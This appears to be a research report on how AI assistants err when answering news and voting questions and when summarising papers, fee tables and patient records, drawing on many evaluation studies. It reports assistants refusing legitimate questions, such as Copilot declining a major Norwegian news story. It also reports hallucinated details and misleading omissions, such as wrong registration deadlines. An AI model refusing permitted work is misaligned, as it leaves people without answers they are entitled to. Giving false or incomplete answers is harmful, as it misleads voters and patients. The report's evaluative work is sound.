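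When Radio France asked Gemini the same question about Musk, Gemini answered that he allegedly had, and quoted jokes from a comedy segment as evidence. It described the segment as a Radio France source without mentioning that it was satire, so someone who had never heard of the programme could not have known this from the answer. The accompanying link led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the quoted material.

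Some answers misled by omission. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough data to investigate only 29 of the 219, including those 25. The answer suggests a share of 11%, but the share among the events investigated was 86%.

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts errors like these into 38 types, 14 of them about sourcing, and illustrates each with answers from the study. A developer could use it as a list of things to test for, but it gives no frequencies, so it offers little help in deciding which types to fix first. Its example of answers that change with the user's apparent nationality is also weak. ChatGPT said Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity said it was aimed mainly at the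 European Union. Because the replies came from different assistants, the difference might have nothing to do with who was asking.

### Comparison with the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in that test, compared with 37% of the BBC's 237 answers in 2025. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large in samples of this size. Accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25% of answers, but chance could explain that smaller drop.

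The two rounds differed in ways that make the improvement hard to measure. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, so the change to free versions in the second may hide some progress. But the second round was probably easier, because coordinating 22 broadcasters meant fixing the questions further ahead, and fewer stories were still developing when the assistants answered. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

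The assistants declined 3% of questions in the BBC's first round but only 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, in the second. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, when they also repeated false claims more often. A lower refusal rate is therefore not necessarily an improvement. But the assistants, like MyCity, sometimes refused legitimate questions. Copilot, for example, told Norway's NRK that a criminal case against a doctor, one of the country's biggest news stories, was off-limits.

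### The graders and their interests

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, even though they all used the same 30 questions. Chance could explain only part of that range. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers in a language, so if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, the results would have ranged from roughly 36% to 54%.

Assistants may be worse in some languages, and they omitted links more often outside English, but language cannot explain all the variation between broadcasters. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports notable flaws in 53% of the German broadcaster's answers, against 37% of the BBC's, although both asked their questions in English. Some journalists were probably stricter than others. The organisers gave them definitions, examples and briefings, and each broadcaster's team rechecked every issue marked as significant.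 However, the organisers do not report how often two journalists agreed on the same answer, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the graders.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and the parent organisation of two of them is suing OpenAI over copyright. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced the results together with a campaign for regulators to enforce existing laws, and DW's director general used them to call for a share of AI companies' revenue. This interest probably affected the choice of criteria more than the individual grades. For example, false credits to Radio France count towards the 45%, and they harm Radio France even when the reader learns something true. The grade for factual accuracy is less open to this objection, because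 anyone can check facts such as who was pope in May 2025.

In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership-research organisation outside the group, presented a repetition of the study that used the same approach. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that the results were similar.

### Voting rules in the 2026 US midterms

Before the November 2026 elections, the US non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned tests of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that by late October the testers had analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions about 63 races.

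NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the October results. On questions about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If the seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

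The researchers concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. In the broadcasters' results, by contrast, the four assistants had almost the same accuracy, while some questions produced five times as many bad answers as others. A voter could therefore have reduced the risk of a bad answer considerably by choosing a different chatbot, but someone asking about the 2025 Myanmar earthquake would have gained little by switching.

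In one error that NPR saw, Claude was asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district and gave deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones. A deadline that is too late is much worse than one that is too early, because someone who believes it may lose the chance to register by that method instead of just registering sooner than necessary.

Chatbots are likely to make systematic errors about voting rules because so many versions of the rules exist. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change with each election. A search can easily return a page that is correct for another state or another year. Scriber (2026), in *Before the Ballot Box, a Ballot Bot?*, notes that poll workers make marks on ballots in North Carolina but not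 in Maryland. Advice that is right in one state could needlessly alarm voters in the other.

Error rates from different election studies are hard to compare. Across all its questions, including those about candidates, IFPG found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5%. The Brennan Center also tested chatbots with conspiracy theories and may have counted smaller mistakes, so both studies could be right despite the sixfold gap.

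### Developer interfaces and public products

Anthropic objected to how IFPG tested Claude. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told NPR that some key safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG did part of the research through an application programming interface (API). An API lets software send text directly to a model and receive the reply. Testers can use it to ask thousands of questions under the same conditions and save every answer.

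Testing a model through an API leaves out the rest of the deployed application, such as its standing instructions, web search and filters, unless the tester supplies equivalents. Some parts, such as a notice displayed beside the answer, have no equivalent.

Two investigations from the 2024 election campaign show that a model can respond very differently through an API than in the public product. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop where election officials and AI researchers questioned five models through APIs and rated more than half of the replies inaccurate and 40% harmful. Asked where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a Philadelphia neighbourhood, Gemini falsely replied that no voting precinct with that code existed. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote* reports that the public versions of Gemini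 and Copilot declined to answer voting questions in a test during the same campaign. A voter using the public Gemini would probably have got a refusal instead of that answer about Philadelphia. The workshop's organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the APIs do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' web pages.

OpenAI had promised to direct people with voting questions to an official website, but CBS News found that the banner for this sometimes failed to appear. No API test could have revealed that failure. Testing the public product is not simple either, because its answers vary. Days after ChatGPT first gave a wrong deadline for returning postal ballots in North Carolina, it gave the right one on a computer and one phone and the wrong one on another phone. A tester using only one device would have missed the inconsistency.

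In reply to Anthropic's objection, IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them comparable. NPR gives no figures from that comparison, and its strength depends on how many questions it covered. With 100 questions by each route, it would almost certainly have revealed a fall in wrong answers from 33% through the API to 10% on the web, but it could easily have missed a fall to 25%. If the comparison was at least that large, missing safeguards could account for some of Claude's errors but are unlikely to account for most. The ranking of the chatbots is less certain, because if IFPG reached some of them through APIs and others through their public pages, part of the difference between them could come from the route.

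Microsoft did not dispute the figures for Copilot. Its spokesperson, Jessica Dash, said the company had improved Copilot's responses to election questions and was still testing, but did not describe the changes. If the changes took effect after IFPG collected its October answers, the rate of one in four was out of date when NPR published it the day before the election.

### How quickly the results age, and what to compare them with

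The broadcasters' study had the same problem. By 16 October 2025, shortly before publication, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 as the default in free ChatGPT. Human grading on this scale takes months, and the EBU has said it is looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television reported that the EBU was still citing the 2025 percentages in July 2026. Those percentages describe assistants from mid-2025 and are a poor estimate of how often today's are wrong. The types of error may last longer than the rates, since an old or satirical page can mislead a newer model too, but that also needs retesting.

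Neither test measured how people would have done without an assistant. The EBU and BBC accept that news organisations make similar mistakes, but they did not grade any human-written answers in the same way. They could have given people ten minutes with a search engine for each of the 30 questions, mixed their answers with the assistants' and asked the journalists to grade both. Without a comparison like this, a 20% rate of serious accuracy problems shows that the assistants need checking, but not whether their users end up better or worse informed.

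The political scientist Yamil Velez made the same point about elections to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said few voters will spend hours researching in a county clerk's office, so it matters what they would use instead of a chatbot. He added that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search, but the AI tools had been growing more accurate.

A team at the University of Maryland is running an experiment that compares voters who use its chatbot, VIOLETS, with voters who read the same information on official websites. According to Scriber, VIOLETS answers from material vetted by state and county election offices and must be able to cite that material for every answer.

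## What summaries of papers, meetings and tables leave out

A chatbot can cite vetted material for every sentence and still mislead by omission. ChatGPT's answer to VRT about extreme weather gave correct figures but omitted how few of the events researchers had been able to investigate. Summaries are especially prone to this because they are supposed to leave things out.

### True statements and missing exceptions

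Suppose a bank's fee table has 12 rules, and the bank's chatbot summarises it for customers. The summary states nine of the rules, all correctly. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's rules that appear in the summary:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{9}{9} = 100\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\% .$$

The three missing rules matter more than their number suggests, because they are the exceptions to the nine standard charges that the summary includes.

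| In the summary | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| The standard monthly fee is £0 | The fee is £8 in any month when the balance falls below £500 |
| The standard charge for a transfer is £0 | Transfers abroad of more than £1,000 cost £25 |
| The standard charge for a cash withdrawal is £0 | Each withdrawal after the fifth in a month costs £2 |

A customer who reads the summary and sends £2,000 abroad will be surprised by a £25 charge, because the summary omits it. The summary contains no hallucinations, so checking for them would not catch the omission.

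Suppose a fee table has 12 rules, three of them exceptions, and a summary omits only those three. There are 220 ways to choose three rules from 12, so a model that dropped three at random would omit exactly the exceptions once in 220 summaries on average. One such summary could be bad luck, but the failure would be systematic if the exceptions were missing from summaries of one fee table after another.

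Real systems also show this gap between precision and recall. *LOOMSUM* (2026) compares methods for summarising long reports that contain both text and tables. On one dataset, the most faithful summaries came from TextRank, an algorithm that copies sentences from the source, which helps it avoid errors. It scored considerably lower on coverage, but a developer who ranked systems by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. *ARC* (2025) examines summaries of legal opinions and scientific papers, and found that no model fully covered the key arguments. Larger models generally covered more of them, and legal opinions were harder than papers.

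### Where a fact can drop out

A fact can be lost at several stages before it reaches a summary. The application must pass the text to the model, and if it uses retrieval, the search must find the right passage. The model must then give the fact enough weight, and the fact must fit within the length limit. If each of the four stages independently kept 95% of the facts, about 81% would reach the summary.

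A summary may give no sign that some text never reached the model, for example because someone forgot an attachment. A checklist can expose the gap. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules of a lending policy. It marked 25 of the 396 checks as "missing information". It also correctly marked some rules as unmet because its input lacked documents that they required. Unlike a plain request to summarise the application, a rule that calls for a document prompts the model to check for it.

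Retrieval can fetch a relevant passage and miss a more important one. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a retrieval system that answered questions about scientific papers and had scientists assess answers about their own work. One question was how engineers had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The scientist judged the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main initial test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. Either retrieval missed the passage about that test or the model received it and did not use it. The answer looks the same either way, so a developer would have to inspect the retrieved passages to know which part to fix.

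A model may also overlook a fact because of where it appears. Older models often missed facts in the middle of a long input, but this effect has become small in the largest models, at least when they answer questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 20 documents and moved the only one containing the answer between five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the language, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B by 6.7 to 9.8 points. Position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

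A question specifies what information to find, while a request for a summary leaves the model to select what matters. The position of information in the source could therefore matter more in summaries than in answers to questions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries matched the beginning of their sources slightly better than the rest. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. These differences are small, but omitting one exception from a summary would barely change its similarity score for a third of a document.

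*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that many models ignore material from the middle of a source. In a meeting, that means neglecting whoever spoke then. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a related finding that when researchers sorted collections of tweets by dialect, the summaries could favour whichever group came first. Training may be the cause. In experiments in *Lost in the Middle* (2025), training models on tasks that required recalling information from anywhere in a long input made them favour the beginning, while training on tasks that relied on recent information made them favour the end. Models trained on both were worse at recalling information from the middle.

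Finally, a length limit forces some facts out. If the bank allows nine sentences with one rule in each, the summary has to drop three rules, but the limit doesn't determine which three. A longer summary may still neglect the same facts. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested models that summarised several videos at once, using a set number of sentences for each. On one dataset, the models covered the middle videos less well than the first and last. Among summaries of exactly the requested length, the gap grew from 0.63 to 3.70 on the study's scale when the number of sentences per video rose from two to six. Text may behave differently, but developers should not assume that a higher word limit will restore the exceptions.

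### Forms and numbered rules

Structured sources seem easier to summarise completely, since each row or field marks something to report. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes one AI agent reading a research paper and filling in a standard form about its experiment. Another agent then uses the form to write code that repeats the experiment, without seeing the paper.

While reading one 55-page paper, the first agent missed three settings that appeared within four sentences on page 30, including a limit on the length of the tested model's output. The form had fields for all three but did not require them, and the second agent went ahead without them. The first agent found the settings when it read the paper again.

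This omission probably improved the result. An agent that worked directly from the paper applied the limit, and 15 of the tested model's 489 answers were invalid, most likely because the model used up its allowance on hidden reasoning. Without the limit, no answers were invalid. The second agent had no way to detect the omission, and it would not have detected a harmful one either.

The lending system worked through its numbered rules one at a time. The 11 applications contained 13 known "policy exceptions", or departures from the bank's own rules, and the system marked 11 of them correctly. It recognised another but marked the rule as satisfied because the application had already disclosed the departure. It completely missed the last one, an absence of covenants, which are the borrower's promises to the lender. With only 13 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55%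 to 98%. The system also raised some false alarms.

This was a test of checking rather than summarising, but the method would suit the fee table. The bank could have the model report on each of the 12 rules in turn, then shorten the result. The shorter version might still omit the exceptions, but the bank would have a complete list to compare it with.

### Research findings without their limits

Scientific papers usually state who took part in a study, what treatment they received and how long it lasted. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether summaries preserve these limits on a study's findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were based on full medical articles.

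They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

- described a result as if it applied to a whole category of people or things, with no quantity attached
- stated the result in the present tense, as a standing fact
- recommended an action

One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. The claim omits the dose, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. These omissions turn a result from one trial into general advice.

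The table shows what share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, had a generalised conclusion. The accuracy request was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
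| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds that a summary would contain a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of a model's summaries generalised after a simple request, about 66% would do so after a request for accuracy. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%, a change that chance could not plausibly explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less often when asked for accuracy, but a change of that size in 100 summaries could be due to chance.

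Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this. Naming the details to keep, such as the dose, participants and duration, might work better, but the experiment did not include such a request. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least random output, than at 0.7.

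Experts had already summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, so the models could be compared with people. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, so these articles could be summarised without dropping the limits on their conclusions. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Press officers or journalists might have done worse than these specialists, who were writing for other doctors.

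The measure probably overstates how often readers would be misled. It counts a change from "was frequent" to "is common" as a broader claim, though that change is harmless in many contexts. In the penultimate draft of the paper, the number of overgeneralising summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, for each of the older models and in every condition. Either tense largely decided the main measure or the table repeats a row by mistake. Cases like dulaglutide are more serious than a change of tense, but the headline rates count both together.

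Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in the study in March 2025, so its rates may not hold for later ones. Most of the newer models they tested generalised more than the older ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) proposes a cause that could also affect later models: models may overestimate the credibility of sweeping scientific statements. But that study, which included DeepSeek-V3.1, examined how models interpret such statements and did not measure how often they put them in summaries.

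### Why omissions are hard to notice

To find an omission, a checker has to notice something that isn't there. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a very simple test of this ability in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes, then showed 14 models the original and shortened versions and asked which lines were missing.

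They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

The fee summary, with perfect precision and 75% recall, would score 86%. The best model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, although a simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same models scored 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deletions.

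Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which determines which parts of its input a model draws on, is the cause. Each part has a "key" that the mechanism can match, and a deleted line has none. When the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because showing the model where to look would make the task easier whatever the cause.

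Later results are much better on two of the three kinds of text. In *Croissant Tasks*, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. But the first full run over all the texts scored only 71% with one prompt and 59% with another. Those scores rose to 96% and 92% after the experimenters split the work into batches, checked that no rows were missing or out of order, and reran faulty batches.

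Code remained difficult, with scores of 45% and 23%. The model found more than 92% of the deleted lines with either prompt, but it also listed many lines that were not missing. An average example had about four deleted lines, and the model listed 13 with one prompt and 26 with the other. A person using it to check code would have had to sort through many false alarms.

Summaries are harder to check than shortened poems. A good summary rewords the source, merges sentences and leaves most of the text out, so comparing lines won't show which omissions are errors. Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, but these judges can also miss omissions. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), one judge flagged 29.3% of worked solutions that contained an invented fact, but only 4.7% of solutions with a required step deleted and 2.0% of intact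 solutions. Some of its passes were defensible, because it was asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. The result still matters for developers who ask a judge only whether a text is correct and assume it will also notice gaps.

Asking a model directly about gaps can produce false alarms. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers to a question. On one type of list, GPT-5.1 detected missing entries 64% of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete. The detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 9 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. For entries that did not belong, the difference was 30 points.

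Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that LLM judges of clinical notes detected more omissions when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one. For the fee table, this method would replace the question "Is anything missing?" with 12 questions, such as "Does the summary give the charge for large transfers abroad?"

People who know the source well can spot omissions more easily. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study noticed incomplete answers about their own papers without prompting. Most people who ask for a summary have not read the source, so they would struggle to notice what is missing.

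### Changing one fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by altering the source and keeping the summary fixed. For example, if the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, they change this to "nearly two thirds" and use a language model to calculate how probable the summary's wording is given each version. The change should make the summary noticeably less probable if it includes "nearly three quarters", and should have less effect if it mentions only "a large share" of schools.

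Let $X$ be the source, $X'$ the altered source and $S$ the summary. The method calculates

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X') ,$$

where $\ell$ is the average logarithm of the probability of each token, a word or piece of a word, in the summary. A small $\Delta$ suggests that the summary omits the fact. In the schools example, $\Delta$ was 0.081 higher for the precise summary than for the vague one, averaged over three replacement figures. If both summaries were 20 tokens long, this would mean that changing the source reduced the precise summary's probability by a factor about five times as large as for the vague one, since $e^{20 \times 0.081}$ is about 5.

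Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a random summary without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The ranges below cover the four models they used to calculate the method's probabilities.

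| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact with up to three alternatives in turn | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for a different example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete unrelated text | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The best alternative method tested, which uses a smaller model to check whether the summary implies the fact, scored 0.640. Unrelated changes gave near-chance results, which shows that the signal comes from the chosen fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so carefully chosen replacements may be unnecessary.

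In the last row, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 when Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording a fact without changing its meaning. Such rewording should not affect the score, but it often changed the summary's probability too. Much of the original signal apparently came from the summary repeating the source's words, so a summary that stated an exception in different words could look as if it had left the exception out. The adjusted figures come from 76 of the 80 pairs and are not exactly comparable with the other rows, but four missing pairs are unlikely to explain a fall this large.

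The score also seems to depend on the kind of fact. With one replacement, the method scored 0.888 on quantities and 0.766 on qualifications, the type of detail missing from the dulaglutide summary. Each score is based on fewer than 25 pairs.

Someone also has to choose the facts to test. This is easy for the fee table, because each of its 12 rules can be tested. Three replacements for each rule, plus one calculation with the original table, would take 37 calculations per summary. An hour-long meeting has no such list of facts, and a checker who missed the importance of a remark would not test for it.

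### Which omissions matter

An omission, in the sense used here, is missing information that the reader needs, which depends on what the reader is going to do. Every summary must leave something out, and a summary of a 55-page paper that kept every fact would be useless. The raw recall figure counts all missing facts, so it penalises a summary for being short. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for hospital summaries, scores salience (whether a fact belongs in the summary) separately from coverage (whether it is there).

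Let $N$ be the set of facts a particular reader needs and $C$ the set that the summary covers. Recall for that reader is

$$R_{\text{reader}} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N|} .$$

The fee summary's recall depends on which rules the reader needs. A customer who keeps a high balance, never sends money abroad and rarely withdraws cash needs only the standard charges, so recall is 100%. Someone about to send £2,000 abroad needs the standard transfer rule and its exception, but the summary includes only one of them, so recall is 50%. For an employee checking the whole table, who needs all 12 rules, recall is 75%.

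A public chatbot serves all these readers and often cannot identify which one is asking. The bank could add a sentence saying that extra charges apply to low balances, large transfers abroad and frequent cash withdrawals. Recall would still be 75% on a strict count of the rules, because the sentence gives none of the amounts. But affected customers would know to look further, much as the "missing line" markers in AbsenceBench showed the models where text had been removed.

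People can agree on what a summary is for and still disagree about what it needs to include. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using written grading rules reached 0.66, although the models and details also differed between the two comparisons. Before reading any output, a bank testing its summaries should therefore write down which rules customers must see. Otherwise, the testers may decide that whatever the model left out was unimportant.

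## Summaries of patient records in hospitals

Nobody has a checklist for testing summaries of a patient's medical record, like the one a bank can make from the 12 rules in its fee table, because what matters in the record depends on why the patient has come in and who is treating them. Hospitals have started using AI summaries of these records anyway, and several research teams have asked doctors to look for what the summaries leave out.

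### From the record to the summary

Epic Systems, a US company, builds a summary tool into its electronic record software for hospitals. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that doctors at UC San Diego Health tried. A doctor chose notes from the patient's record, and the tool sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same fixed instructions for every specialty. The tool worked only with hospital discharge summaries and physicians' notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics. The input and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens.

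In early 2026 UCLA began a 90-day randomised trial of Epic's tool with 284 clinicians to guide the tool's introduction across the health system, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. A copy of the trial's registration published by Syfrah (2026) gives a limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes. At roughly four characters per token, 24,000 characters is about 6,000 tokens, so this could be the San Diego limit with some room set aside for the instructions and the summary. Those 24,000 characters hold only about 4,000 words, or five emergency department notes of 800 words each.

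Unless the clinician chooses the notes, the UCLA version automatically selects recent ones. The summary then omits any older information that those notes don't repeat. Suppose a drug failed to control a patient's epilepsy in 2019, and the patient has since had 30 appointments about diabetes. The summary could describe all 30 correctly without mentioning the drug. This omission would be systematic because it follows from the selection rule. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, lists an earlier treatment failure among the facts that a fluent summary may leave out.

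*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule at a neonatal unit in India. For most sections of the discharge summary, the software kept only the last 8,000 characters of source text. The developers exempted feeding and medication because these matter most when a baby goes home. The cuts mainly affected babies who had stayed longest. When the software found nothing for a section, it wrote "Not documented during admission", which would be false if the information was in the part it had cut.

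Stanford's ChatEHR can handle records far longer than the San Diego limit. The user chooses a period and the types of data, and the software collects the notes, orders, test results and records from other hospitals. If these exceed the model's limit, the software splits them and processes the parts in parallel. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 65% of queries involved at least 120,000 tokens, nearly 15 times the San Diego limit. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users held more than 23,000 sessions, and about 30% of queries were requests for a summary.

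Even a tool with a high input limit will miss information it never receives. Another Epic tool, which drafts summaries of hospital stays, can read 128,000 tokens. But Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* that, at a Dutch hospital, the tool received laboratory results, scans and vital signs only if someone had mentioned them in a note. An abnormal blood result that no one had written about could not appear in the summary.

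### What ten doctors noticed

Ten physicians tested the San Diego tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before the hospital put it into use. They rated 208 summaries and wrote comments on 147. Two reviewers then sorted the comments into 11 categories, six of which are shown in the table.

| Comment | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71 | Great summary of a complex patient |
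| Missing information | 46 | No mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant |
| Token limit or other technical limit | 27 | The tool could take in only two notes |
| Confusing information | 20 | An unexplained jump from migraines to a routine check-up |
| Irrelevant information | 17 | Bunions and chickenpox in a summary for a colonoscopy |
| Hallucination or error | 5 | "Moderate" narrowing of a heart valve where the note had "severe" |

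The tool left out the transplant assessment even though it was in one of the notes being summarised, so a higher token limit would not have prevented that omission. A higher limit would have helped the doctor whose summary covered only two notes and left out everything in the others. The 27 comments about limits therefore probably include more omissions. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the single set of instructions also contributed, since emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things in a record.

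These counts can't be read as error rates, because the doctors commented only on what they noticed. They left no comment on 61 of the 208 summaries, which may still have contained errors. The reviewers assigned 221 labels to the comments on the other 147, so one summary could count under several headings. The omission count of 46 equals 31% of the summaries with comments and 22% of all summaries. Neither figure is the share of summaries with an omission, because a doctor could report a missing fact only after remembering it or finding it in the notes.

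Hallucinations can escape notice too. A doctor who read "moderate" and did not open the cardiology note would not have known to report an error. The doctors made 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations, but the true ratio of omissions to hallucinations could be quite different. The positive ratings are even weaker evidence, because some doctors rated a summary positively and then criticised it in their comments.

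### GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits

To get an error rate, someone has to compare every summary with its source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 visits to the emergency department at UC San Francisco. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 one doctor's note from each visit and asked for a discharge summary with no added information. Two emergency medicine residents then independently checked each summary against the note, section by section.

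Omissions appeared in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies, meaning statements that the note contradicted, in 10%. A third had no errors. The model is now old, so these rates are out of date, but the distribution of errors is still informative.

Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the patient's complaint (10%). The model left out a heart murmur, a cut and a concern about a paracetamol overdose, among other things. The team had excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more, so the model received every remaining note in full and lost these details when summarizing.

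Most hallucinations concerned the plan for the patient's care or other events of the visit. The model often added follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, or advice about when to return to hospital. Discharge summaries usually contain such details, which may be why the model added them when the note had none.

The measured hallucination rate is probably higher than a hospital would see with complete notes, because the researchers had removed identifying details and the model sometimes filled the gaps. These additions made up 15 of the 48 hallucinations they classified. They also included the error with the highest harm score, 6 on a scale from 0 to 7, which attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

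Two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a suspected stroke, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure. Most errors were much less serious, with average scores of 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations.

Systematic checking found hallucinations in 42% of summaries, whereas the San Diego doctors mentioned them in only five comments. The tools and notes differed, and the removed details inflated the 42% figure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that doctors reading for their own purposes overlook many unsupported statements.

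### AI summaries compared with doctors' own

Doctors also leave things out of summaries, so an AI tool's omission rate is easier to interpret next to theirs. Mehri and colleagues compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week in April 2025 at the University Medical Centre Groningen. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and Epic's tool generated the other with GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated each pair without being told which was which.

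| Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both raters | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Average length | 124 words | 204 words |

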